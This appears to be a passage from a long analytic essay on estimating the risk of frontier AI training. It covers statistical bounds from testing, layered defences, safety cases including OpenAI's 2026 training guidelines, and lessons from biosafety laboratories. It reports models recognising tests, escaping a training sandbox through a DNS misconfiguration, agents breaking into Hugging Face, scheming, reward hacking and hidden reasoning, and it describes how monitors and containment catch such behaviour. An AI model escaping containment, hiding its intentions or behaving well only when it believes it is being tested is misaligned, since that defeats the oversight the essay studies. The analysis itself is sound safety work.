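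A model may also recognise that it is being tested, as Dalrymple and colleagues warned. Suppose it recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 30,000 of three million clean trials show how it acts when it believes the situation is real, and the bound weakens from one in a million to one in 10,000. Nobody can make this correction without knowing what share of the tests the model recognises. If it recognises all of them, the trials give no bound on its behaviour in real use.

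### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Some researchers have tried to get more information from each test than a pass or a fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured the probability that a given query would produce a harmful output. A query that the model refuses almost every time may still produce a harmful output once in 10,000 attempts, and a pass-or-fail test would usually miss this.

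They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. They first converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the top scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extended it to larger numbers of queries. From 1,000 queries, for instance, they could estimate the highest probability among 100,000.

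They tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst single query were that close. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have missed badly. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

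Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned behaviour. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions for a model and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, but they caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

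This method can estimate lower rates than counting clean trials can, since 900 clean trials can only rule out rates above about one in 300. But it assumes that the rarest cases continue the trend of the less rare ones. The researchers tested this assumption over at most three orders of magnitude. They left for later work estimates of the forecasts' uncertainty and the effect of real queries differing from test queries. A laboratory can use the forecasts to learn that a problem is likely to appear at scale, but without a confidence level they are not a guarantee.

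*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a method that estimates the probability of a particular rare event by sampling a model's internal activity. Its estimates could be used in forecasts like the earlier ones by Jones and colleagues. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for finding realistic examples of a rare behaviour, and none was both efficient and faithful to the model's actual behaviour. None of the earlier training-based methods beat the simple baseline of sampling from the model until the behaviour appears and then training on those examples. For a behaviour that occurs once in a billion outputs, that sampling takes as much computation as ordinary testing.

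### The arithmetic of several layers

Defence in depth could greatly reduce the testing needed if the layers fail independently. Suppose three layers each miss 1% of dangerous events, a rate that a few hundred trials per layer could support. With independent failures, all three miss the same event with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The laboratory would have needed fewer than a thousand trials to reach a figure that normally takes three million clean ones.

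As in the earlier example with four layers, a common-cause failure would undo most of this gain. If a tenth of each layer's misses come from a cause that defeats all three layers at once, that cause contributes 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000, and the independent misses add less than one in a million. For the shared cause to add no more than one in a million, it could account for at most one in 10,000 of each layer's misses.

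Layers can fail together even without a shared fault, because some events are harder to catch than others. If 1% of escape attempts are so subtle that each layer misses half of them, and each layer misses only about 0.5% of the rest, every layer still misses about 1% overall. But all three layers miss a subtle attempt one time in eight, so together they miss about one in 800 of all attempts. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in programs that separate teams write to the same specification. When one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the others are more likely to fail on it too.

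In an experiment that Butler and Finelli recount, Knight and Leveson produced 27 versions of a program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers confirmed the result.

It is also hard to show that layers are independent enough. Butler and Finelli describe three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours but fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate of about three in 100 million per hour. The true rate would be over 300 times higher. Ruling out such an error would take as much testing as measuring the whole system directly.

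The FAA deals with this by requiring designers to show that failures are independent. Any failures they can't show to be independent count as a single failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic. Under such a rule, an AI laboratory that used copies of one model to monitor actions, investigate alerts and maintain the sandbox would have trouble claiming three independent layers of protection. The same problem arises across the industry when several laboratories share a testing contractor.

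### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every figure so far comes from an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for that. Let X be the harm and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety analysis normally gives only P(X | A), the probability of harm if the argument is sound. The second half of the formula adds the probability of harm if the argument is unsound, multiplied by the chance that it is unsound.

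Suppose a laboratory claims that three independent layers will all miss an event once in a million times, but there is a 5% chance that the layers are not independent and that their joint miss rate is one in 1,000. The first half of the formula gives about one in a million, and the second gives 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The total is about one in 20,000, roughly 50 times the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the layers are not independent. Adding layers until the claimed rate was one in a billion would hardly change the total.

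Error rates in other fields offer a rough check on whether 5% is too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1–1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in the top journals. They treat such rates as a minimum, because retraction catches only serious and noticeable errors. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, although lives depended on the arithmetic. An argument about a new kind of AI system could be more or less reliable than these papers and calculations. But in this example, the chance of a flaw would have to be below one in 1,000 for the claimed figure to make up even half of the total.

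Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a flaw by dividing it into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it fits the case, and whether the calculations are correct. For a network barrier, the computer science and the calculations might be sound while the model leaves out a name server that forwards requests. OpenAI's September failure, which came from a DNS mistake, would count as a flaw in the model.

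When an argument about a moderate risk is uncertain, the risk could just as well be lower than claimed as higher. But when the claimed probability is one in a billion, the risk could be much higher and only very slightly lower. Ord and colleagues also address the objection that no evidence could ever be enough because any argument might be flawed. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If it also had a 5% chance of being wrong, both would fail only 0.25% of the time, and the total in the example would fall to about one in 290,000. However, the two arguments would have to rest on different assumptions, which is the same difficulty that arose with the layers.

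### Combining tests with prior evidence

The rule of three uses only the test results, which seems wasteful if engineers have also verified the kernel and inspected the network. A Bayesian calculation can include this knowledge, but the assessor normally has to state a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people could defend one in detail.

Conservative Bayesian inference does not require the assessor to choose a single prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the assessor considers every prior that fits the available evidence, updates each one on the test results, and reports the most pessimistic conclusion. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the prior that leads to that conclusion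 as the most conservative belief the evidence allows.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a barrier has no exploitable flaw, but doesn't say how high the escape rate would be if it had one. The laboratory wants 95% confidence that the escape rate is at most one in 1,000 runs. In the worst case, the assessor's remaining 10% is all on a rate just above one in 1,000, where a failure would be hardest to notice. After n clean runs, the odds in favour of the claim are 9 divided by 0.999ⁿ. They reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 750 runs, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. An assessor who was only 50% sure at the start would need about 2,900 runs, almost as many as the rule of three requires.

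The same formula shows how little a small number of tests adds. After 100 clean runs, the assessor's confidence rises only from 90% to just under 91%. Littlewood and Strigini found the same at higher reliability. With a target of a million hours and only a thousand hours of testing, the observer essentially has to believe at the outset that the system will meet the target.

More testing does not always help, either. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines cases where one test result may depend on another. A long record without failures could then mean that the system is good, or that the tests kept repeating the same easy case. When the other evidence is weak, a sufficiently cautious assessor can become less confident in the bound as tests without failures accumulate.

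Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that probability is the natural way to express doubt about design faults, and that a calculation is useful even when it reveals limited grounds for confidence. They were disagreeing with engineers who conclude that nobody should put probabilities on design faults because the figures tempt people to deceive themselves. They also suggested using proofs and careful engineering to support a stated probability that a system has no faults at all, since these give little evidence about whether it fails once in 10,000 or once in a million uses. The conservative method needs this kind of prior. The assessor still has to justify the 90%, and for a whole laboratory the justification has to cover the model and the staff as well as the barrier.

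## Safety cases for training runs

An assessor who is 90% sure that a barrier has no exploitable flaw should be able to explain why. In high-hazard industries, this explanation is usually a safety case. Engineers can include proofs and test statistics in it, along with other evidence, such as how well the staff follow procedures or what behaviour the training rewards.

### From reactors to oil platforms

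*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In a safety case, the operator, who knows the plant best, should argue that it is safe, and a regulator should decide whether the argument is good enough.

The North Sea oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, the night shift on the platform started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas condensate leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. The platform's system of written permits should have prevented this. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator submit a safety case for each installation, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made this a legal duty. On his recommendation,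 the government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive.

Under this kind of regulation, the law sets goals, and the operator chooses how to meet them and defends that choice. This suits an industry whose installations all differ, and it would seem to suit AI laboratories, whose models change every few months. It also demands more of the regulator, who has to judge the operator's argument instead of checking compliance with a list of rules.

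### How engineers build one

A safety case starts with a top claim about a particular system in a particular setting. This claim is too broad to test, so the writers divide it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a test result, an inspection record or a proof to be evidence for or against it. Notes on context define the terms and specify when the case applies, including the system version, site and dates. The writers also record specific reasons why a step might be wrong, and either answer each one or accept it as part of the remaining risk.

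A safety case needs an explanation of why a test result, if correct, makes a claim likely to be true, but authors often leave this step out. Feakins and colleagues found an AI template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack is linked directly to the evidence, with no reasoning in between. Many engineers draw the whole argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with different shapes for claims, reasoning, context and evidence, so that such gaps are easy to see. By 2014, about three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN, which is evidence of the notation's popularity but not of how many accidents it has prevented.

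The top claim of a short safety case for a single training run might be that a particular model will not cause serious harm outside the laboratory during a four-week RL run. The context would be that the cluster has no live internet access, the network settings have not changed since the first day, and the model may use only the tools on a fixed list. Four sub-claims could support the top claim.

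| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely tries to get outside access | Alignment tests and transcripts from earlier runs | The model may recognise the tests |
| If it tries, the barriers hold | Attacks on the network by the laboratory's strongest models | Someone may change a setting after the attacks |
| If the barriers fail, staff stop the run before serious harm occurs | Past alert times and drills with the stop system | The next model may act faster than the last one |
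| Nothing that staff take out of the run causes serious harm | Checks on code, data and results before anyone uses them | The checkers may miss subtle sabotage |

An escape leads to serious harm only if the first three sub-claims are all false. The fourth sub-claim has no backup, because the barriers and the stop system don't apply to material that staff carry out themselves.

Some of this evidence already exists. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet and contact agents they should not contact. When a model got out through the DNS mistake in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed the July attack on Hugging Face through its newer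 monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That is a wide margin, but the engineers already knew about this attack when they built the monitors. The July agents also took more than a day to break in, and a model that already knew a way into its target might need only minutes.

The weakest part of the sketch is its assumption, missing from the table, that evidence from before the run still holds later. As with clean trials, it may not hold in the fourth week, because training keeps changing the model. If the change matters, the first three sub-claims may all fail together, which would be a common-cause failure in the argument itself. The laboratory could reduce this problem by letting the case expire after a fixed number of training updates, or as soon as the model passes a hacking test it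 failed at the start. Staff would then have to repeat the tests on the latest checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training) or stop the run.

### The first proposals for AI

Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen set out the first detailed framework for advanced AI in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). They sorted the possible arguments into four types:

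- **Inability.** The system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control.** The system might be able to, but the measures around it would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness.** The system could cause a catastrophe despite those measures, but it will behave as its developers intend.
- **Deference.** AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the system to be safe.

Developers can rely on inability arguments only while their models are weak, so the authors expected them to need the later types of argument as capabilities grew. OpenAI's strongest models have probably passed that point in cybersecurity, because the company rates one of them "Critical". In the sketch, the first sub-claim is about trustworthiness, and the second and third are about control. None of the three is a claim that the model would be unable to do harm if it got out.

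Clymer and his co-authors concentrated on deployment, though they noted that a developer could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) wanted developers to be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, meaning that it does not pose unacceptable risk. They counted design, training, fine-tuning and the addition of safeguards as development. They divided a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and discussed how companies and governments might use one. They acknowledged that it was still largely unclear what a safety case for frontier AI would look like.

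Anthropic and Google DeepMind soon mentioned safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them in 2024. Its researchers then published sketches and templates, several of which built on the framework by Clymer and his co-authors.

### What assurance engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues think that this literature uses the name "safety case" without most of the method. They work at the University of York, where Timothy Kelly wrote an influential thesis on safety arguments in 1999, so they know the older tradition well and have some stake in it. They point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in other industries. That record is no reason to adopt the AI version if it uses none of the techniques that made safety cases work elsewhere.

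Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise the timing of these safety cases. In the established method, engineers start the case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system. Most of the AI papers describe a case that the developer writes when the model is finished, and that treats the system as safe because tests found nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues compare this with jet engines. Manufacturers fire birds at engines before selling them, but the engines are safe mainly because of decisions engineers made throughout the design.

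Feakins and colleagues also object to how these papers define harm. Clymer and his co-authors limited their framework to catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a developer giving a model the wrong goal, a well-known hazard. It would be odd to call this a hazardous event only once the damage reached a certain sum. They also disagree with researchers at the AI Security Institute, who imply that arguments about organisational culture matter only for weaker systems. They reply that a more capable and opaque model probably needs a more careful organisation around it. The September escape supports their view, since it began with an ordinary configuration mistake.

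The proposed alternative begins with a risk assessment. Developers list the hazards, remove those they can, and make the rest less likely or less severe. They record the remaining risk, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept it. British safety law's standard for this decision is ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires the owner to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

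For example, a model retains some information about biological and chemical weapons because its training data is too large for anyone to remove every mention of them. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Since this works imperfectly, the developer also trains it to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone then has to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues treat scheming, where a model secretly works against its developers, in a similar way. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that training models to reason about safety rules cut scheming from over 10% to under 1% in their tests. The scheming that remains might count as residual risk.

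The top claim in their own worked case is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide it into two hazardous events: the model helps someone build weapons of mass destruction, or it only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each event, they list controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, with evidence for each. Markers on the tree show where the author must also state their confidence.

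This structure is better than a pile of test results, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is whether any laboratory has enough evidence. The worked case draws on published research on AI safety in general, so it shows only what kind of evidence belongs in each place. ALARP also helps less than Feakins and colleagues suggest. They note that the severity of an existential catastrophe looks infinite and offer ALARP as a way around that problem. But if the harm is infinite, no cost of reducing the risk further could be disproportionate, and the risk owner could never stop. Somebody would have to put a finite value on the catastrophe before anyone could use ALARP.

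### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* eight days after the September escape. It covers training, which most of the earlier papers had neglected. OpenAI says that nobody should continue a frontier RL run without structured safety documentation. "Ideally" this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because it expects each gain in capability to bring new complexity, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

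The documentation has to cover alignment, containment and monitoring. OpenAI's first alignment concern is reward hacking, in which training reinforces a trick that earns the model a high score. The Indian Express reports that AI agents and human reviewers should search the training data for flaws that could lead to such tricks, and that graders should penalise models for exploiting them. Staff should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a threshold above which further progress is blocked. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions.

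To test containment, staff should attack the sandboxes, the infrastructure that hosts them and every service the model can access, including the stored copy of the web. They should use checkpoints from frontier training runs as the attackers, after analysing whether the exercise is safe. This helps with the weakest part of the sketch because the attacker improves along with the model, although the latest checkpoint is always somewhat behind the model still in training. The laboratory should also log its agents' actions to storage that nobody can overwrite, so that a model cannot hide what it did and an employee cannot edit the logs by accident.

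The monitoring should have high recall, meaning it misses few cases even if it raises more false alarms. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* adds that this applies to known types of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI also wants to be able to trace everything a misaligned model has contributed to, such as training data it wrote or other models' work it graded, so that staff can undo the effects. This tracing would support the fourth sub-claim in the sketch.

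Bu gives the fullest account of how people should then review the document:

1. Another member of the team writes a dissenting report. The dissenter looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
2. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run alone.
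3. The senior leaders in charge of the run are directly responsible for the case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.
4. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can see the case. Auditors get enough access to check whether it is valid.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security flaw, the company immediately starts a prepared plan for pausing every run it affects.

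The last rule does the most to keep the document from being a form that someone completes once. Several runs may share a network, so one DNS mistake could undermine the case for all of them. The separate vetoes are also stricter than a majority vote, since one doubtful reviewer can stop a run. But all three reviewers read the same document and work for the same company, which wants the model. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold all the power. The performance reviews give leaders a reason to prevent incidents, but perhaps also a reason to classify an incident as minor.

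After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause by repeating parts of training with one element changed or removed, or by sampling the model's behaviour again from the same point. Employees can ask to see the original transcripts. OpenAI intends to notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and to publish its findings after the investigation. Mowshowitz wants an attempted escape to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. This seems right for a safety case, because a blocked attempt is evidence against the claim that the model rarely tries to escape.

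The guidelines cover only RL training, and The Indian Express notes that they leave out internal and external deployment. By the standard of Feakins and colleagues, OpenAI has therefore moved the safety case earlier but still treats the stages of a model's life separately. Mowshowitz thinks the full list would put the field far ahead of where it was but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his concerns is that people writing a safety case list the risks they can think of and then treat the list as complete.

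Mowshowitz quotes Sean Heelan, who reads OpenAI's position as being that its RL must go ahead and that it will try to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks outsiders are entitled to expect that training happens only with a guarantee that it will not interfere with other people's systems, and that the difficulty of giving this guarantee is the laboratory's problem. Mowshowitz would accept some interference if OpenAI could and did pay for all the damage, but not if the damage had no limit. An offshore operator has to satisfy a public regulator that its risk is acceptable, whereas under the guidelines OpenAI's executives decide what is acceptable.

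The guidelines mostly use the word "should", and in September OpenAI was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them within weeks. In November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It said these requirements slow its releases but give it "greater confidence to safely move forward". This is good evidence that the company uses the procedure, but it doesn't establish how strong the arguments are. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company has asked outside assessors to complement the cases with their own work.

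OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since suggested that other companies do something similar. They proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. They left open who would enforce the thresholds and what part governments might play.

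### Measuring confidence in a case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to measure how far a reader should believe a safety case. They took an argument that a model is unable to give dangerous help with cyberattacks and applied Assurance 2.0, a method in which authors search systematically for defeaters, or doubts that could undermine a step in the argument. The researchers then needed probabilities for the lowest-level claims, which rest directly on the evidence.

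The researchers used a Delphi panel to produce these estimates. Experts on such a panel normally make separate estimates, read each other's reasons anonymously and then revise their figures, sometimes over several rounds. The researchers used language models for all the experts to make the estimates easier to reproduce and the reasoning easier to inspect. They still found it difficult to put a number on confidence, but they concluded that producing the estimates can improve the safety case. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first, and ways to explain the remaining doubt to executives.

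A panel of language models may give consistent but wrong answers, especially if the models were trained on similar data. Using such a panel would be particularly problematic in a safety case about whether such models are trustworthy.

Even with reliable estimates for each claim, overall confidence depends on whether the doubts about them are independent. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in each of the four sub-claims in the sketch. If their doubts are independent, the chance that the first three are all false is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Confidence in the top claim is then about 95%, with nearly all the doubt coming from the fourth sub-claim. But if the 5% doubt about each of the first three is the same doubt, that the model will change during the run, there is a one in 20 chance that all three are false. Confidence in the top claim then drops to about 90%. The chance of harm may be lower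 than the remaining 10%, because a run can go well even when the argument for it is wrong.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias. People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook contrary evidence. In a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in certification, she argued that analysts should try to show how the system could be unsafe.

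The best-known example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force maritime patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the fleet about two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger that leaking fuel could reach a very hot air duct. The people who prepared the case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the work as a formality. BAE Systems handed the case over with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved it without checking it properly.

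Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety" and blame it on badly done safety cases. They think a case that grows out of risk management from the start of a project is much less likely to end up as a rubber stamp. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep the method, but with shorter documents written by the people who operate the equipment. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that the writers would concentrate on what could go wrong. The Ministry of Defence later considered risk cases and rejected them.

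Clymer and his co-authors suggested writing a risk case alongside each safety case so that reviewers could compare the two. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. They are right about the history, but that doesn't show that using both is a bad idea. OpenAI's dissenting report is much the same as a risk case, and it is the guidelines' most direct answer to Leveson. It could still fail, as the checking of the Nimrod safety case did. QinetiQ had the job of checking that case, but this did no good without a serious effort to find mistakes. A dissenter at OpenAI would need time, access to the evidence and no reason to fear for their career. They might also write more freely if someone outside the training team chose them.

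### Would companies write good cases in time?

In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research argued that companies were unlikely to produce high-assurance cases if very powerful AI arrived within a few years. These cases are thorough, auditable arguments that such an AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. He thought the necessary research was difficult and might not be ready, and that a company with competitors close behind would probably not wait for it. He concluded that safety researchers should put less effort into meeting this standard and more into measures that reduce the risk even if nobody can show that it is low.

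Later that year, in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argued that safety cases also have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they worsen a company's thinking about risk. He would prefer companies to collect evidence and report how much risk they think there is. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already does this, because developers have to gather evidence about risk throughout the project. They think his criticism applies to the AI version of the method but not to the original.

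Events since then support part of Greenblatt's argument. OpenAI now writes safety cases, but it calls the rigour of older industries an aspiration and continues to train models without having reached it. If he meant that companies will never hold back, he seems to have been too pessimistic, because OpenAI halted its most capable models for 11 days and cancelled a release. However, those were short interruptions after specific problems, and waiting for a high-assurance safety case might take years.

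Feakins and colleagues do not really answer his point about incentives. A risk report can state that the risk is 3% and that the company intends to go ahead anyway, but a safety case has to conclude that the risk is acceptable. If a training team cannot honestly reach that conclusion, the company has to stop the run or change what it means by "acceptable", and under OpenAI's guidelines the company decides which.

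## The record of high-containment biology laboratories

For decades, biology laboratories have matched their precautions to the danger of the work, so there is some record of how often such a system fails. Anthropic took the idea for its safety policy from these laboratories.

### Biosafety levels and their AI copy

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels (BSL). BSL-1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and BSL-2 is for moderate risks such as *Salmonella*. BSL-3 is for microbes that can spread through the air and may kill, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. BSL-4 is for life-threatening infections with no known treatment, such as Ebola.

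Each biosafety level (BSL) combines working practices, equipment and building design, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager. At BSL-2, staff use a ventilated cabinet for any step likely to throw droplets into the air. A BSL-3 laboratory also needs two sets of doors and a ventilation system that draws air inwards. At BSL-4, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply, or handle the microbes through gloves fixed to an airtight cabinet.

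The requirements for each biosafety level don't come with a failure rate. The US guidelines, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, rank the levels by how much protection they give to staff, the environment and the community. A laboratory can conclude that BSL-3 protects people better than BSL-2, but it can't look up how many infections to expect in a year at either level.

Inspections have the same limit. *Assessment of biorisk management systems in high containment laboratories* gives checklist scores for 32 European laboratories at BSL-3 and BSL-4. Fourteen got full marks for ventilation, and two scored 0.58 out of 1. These scores measure conformity, so they don't show how much more likely an accident is in a laboratory that scored 0.58 than in one that got full marks.

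Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASL) in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and said it had modelled them loosely on biosafety levels. ASL-1 is for systems that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 is for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities, and ASL-3 is for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left ASL-4 to be defined later and has since rewritten the policy.

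Under this scheme, a model's capabilities largely determine which safeguards it needs. Biologists have become wary of such a direct link. The World Health Organization thinks that earlier editions of its laboratory manual misled readers into matching the laboratory's level to the danger of the microbe. The risk also depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff. Similarly, a model can do more damage with internet access and a careless operator than in a sealed cluster.

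### Infections and escapes since 2000

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes, drawn from a medical database and three collections of biosafety reports. An infection here means that someone probably caught a disease through laboratory work, and an escape means that a microbe got past a containment barrier. In 12 of the escapes, the microbe got beyond the laboratory's outer barrier.

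Most of the infections involved fairly ordinary microbes. *Salmonella* Typhimurium caused half of them, including 109 in one American outbreak among students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones. Only three involved microbes in the most dangerous of the four risk groups. Procedural errors accounted for 69% of the infections.

A few of the escapes were much more serious. In 2003 and 2004, the virus that causes SARS, a severe lung disease, escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The Beijing escape exposed 747 people and led to 11 cases. According to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, the Taiwanese escape was from a BSL-4 laboratory, the highest biosafety level. The largest outbreak began in 2019 at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, where staff had reportedly used expired disinfectant. It infected 10,528 people with brucellosis, a bacterial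 disease that people usually catch from animals.

Blacksell and colleagues attribute ten of the 16 escapes to procedural errors and give no cause for five. The only escape they attribute to engineering happened in August 2007 at Pirbright in southern England, where a government-funded institute and a vaccine company both worked with foot-and-mouth virus. Contaminated wastewater leaked from old, damaged drains, and the virus reached nearby farms. The laboratories' cabinets and airlocks would not have prevented this even if they had worked perfectly, because the drains carried the virus past them. In an AI laboratory, a name server that forwards requests to the internet could similarly carry data past other safeguards.

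### Missing reports and missing denominators

These figures are almost certainly too low. Blacksell and colleagues could count only publicly reported accidents, and they warn that most may be missing. Nine online reports supplied 166 of the 309 infections, so the total would have been less than half as large without them. The United States accounts for 238 infections and Africa for five, which probably reflects differences in reporting more than differences in how many accidents occur.

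Blacksell and colleagues probably missed many infections. They found three in Canada in almost 22 years, but El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, most of whom worked for the country's public health agency, described nine in only six years in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (2022). Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025) later found 712 infections worldwide between 2000 and 2024. That is more than twice as many as Blacksell and colleagues found, and the three extra years seem unlikely to explain the difference. Most of the people infected in the nine Canadian cases were well educated and had years of experience with pathogens, so better training alone might not have prevented these accidents.

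Staff may also fail to notice an infection, or assume they caught it outside work. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* reports no infections among a small group of possibly exposed workers, but it describes the risk of catching influenza in a laboratory as unknown. It adds that only a large study of blood samples could further support its finding.

To calculate a failure rate, researchers also need to know how much work the laboratories did. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, note that nobody has an official count of the world's BSL-3 laboratories. There are several thousand, including 1,362 in the United States in 2008. US laboratories that handled select agents, which are closely regulated microbes and toxins, sent the government 639 reports of releases between 2004 and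 2010. Eleven of these involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person. This is among the better records, but it covers one country, where laboratories are legally required to report releases.

### How little of the practice anyone has tested

Experiments on each precaution might supply a failure rate if accident records can't. Kimman, Smit and Klein (2008), in *Evidence-Based Biosafety*, looked for such evidence and found little, most of it fragmentary. They also found that investigators could not identify a direct cause for most laboratory infections. In those cases, either a failure went unnoticed or the containment was not good enough even though staff followed the rules.

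This seems to conflict with the 69% that Blacksell and colleagues attribute to procedural errors, but their category includes both suspected and confirmed breaches, as well as poor training and the wrong choice of protective equipment. An investigator who finds an infected worker and no broken equipment may well suspect a breach. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the procedures would have worked if everyone had followed them.

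*The Biosafety Research Road Map*, a later project by WHO, the World Organisation for Animal Health and the think tank Chatham House, also starts from gaps in the evidence. It warns that an unsound procedure can give staff a false sense of security and an unnecessary one can distract them. An AI laboratory that adds a safeguard after every incident, without testing whether the old ones help, could create both problems.

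### Two estimates 40 million times apart

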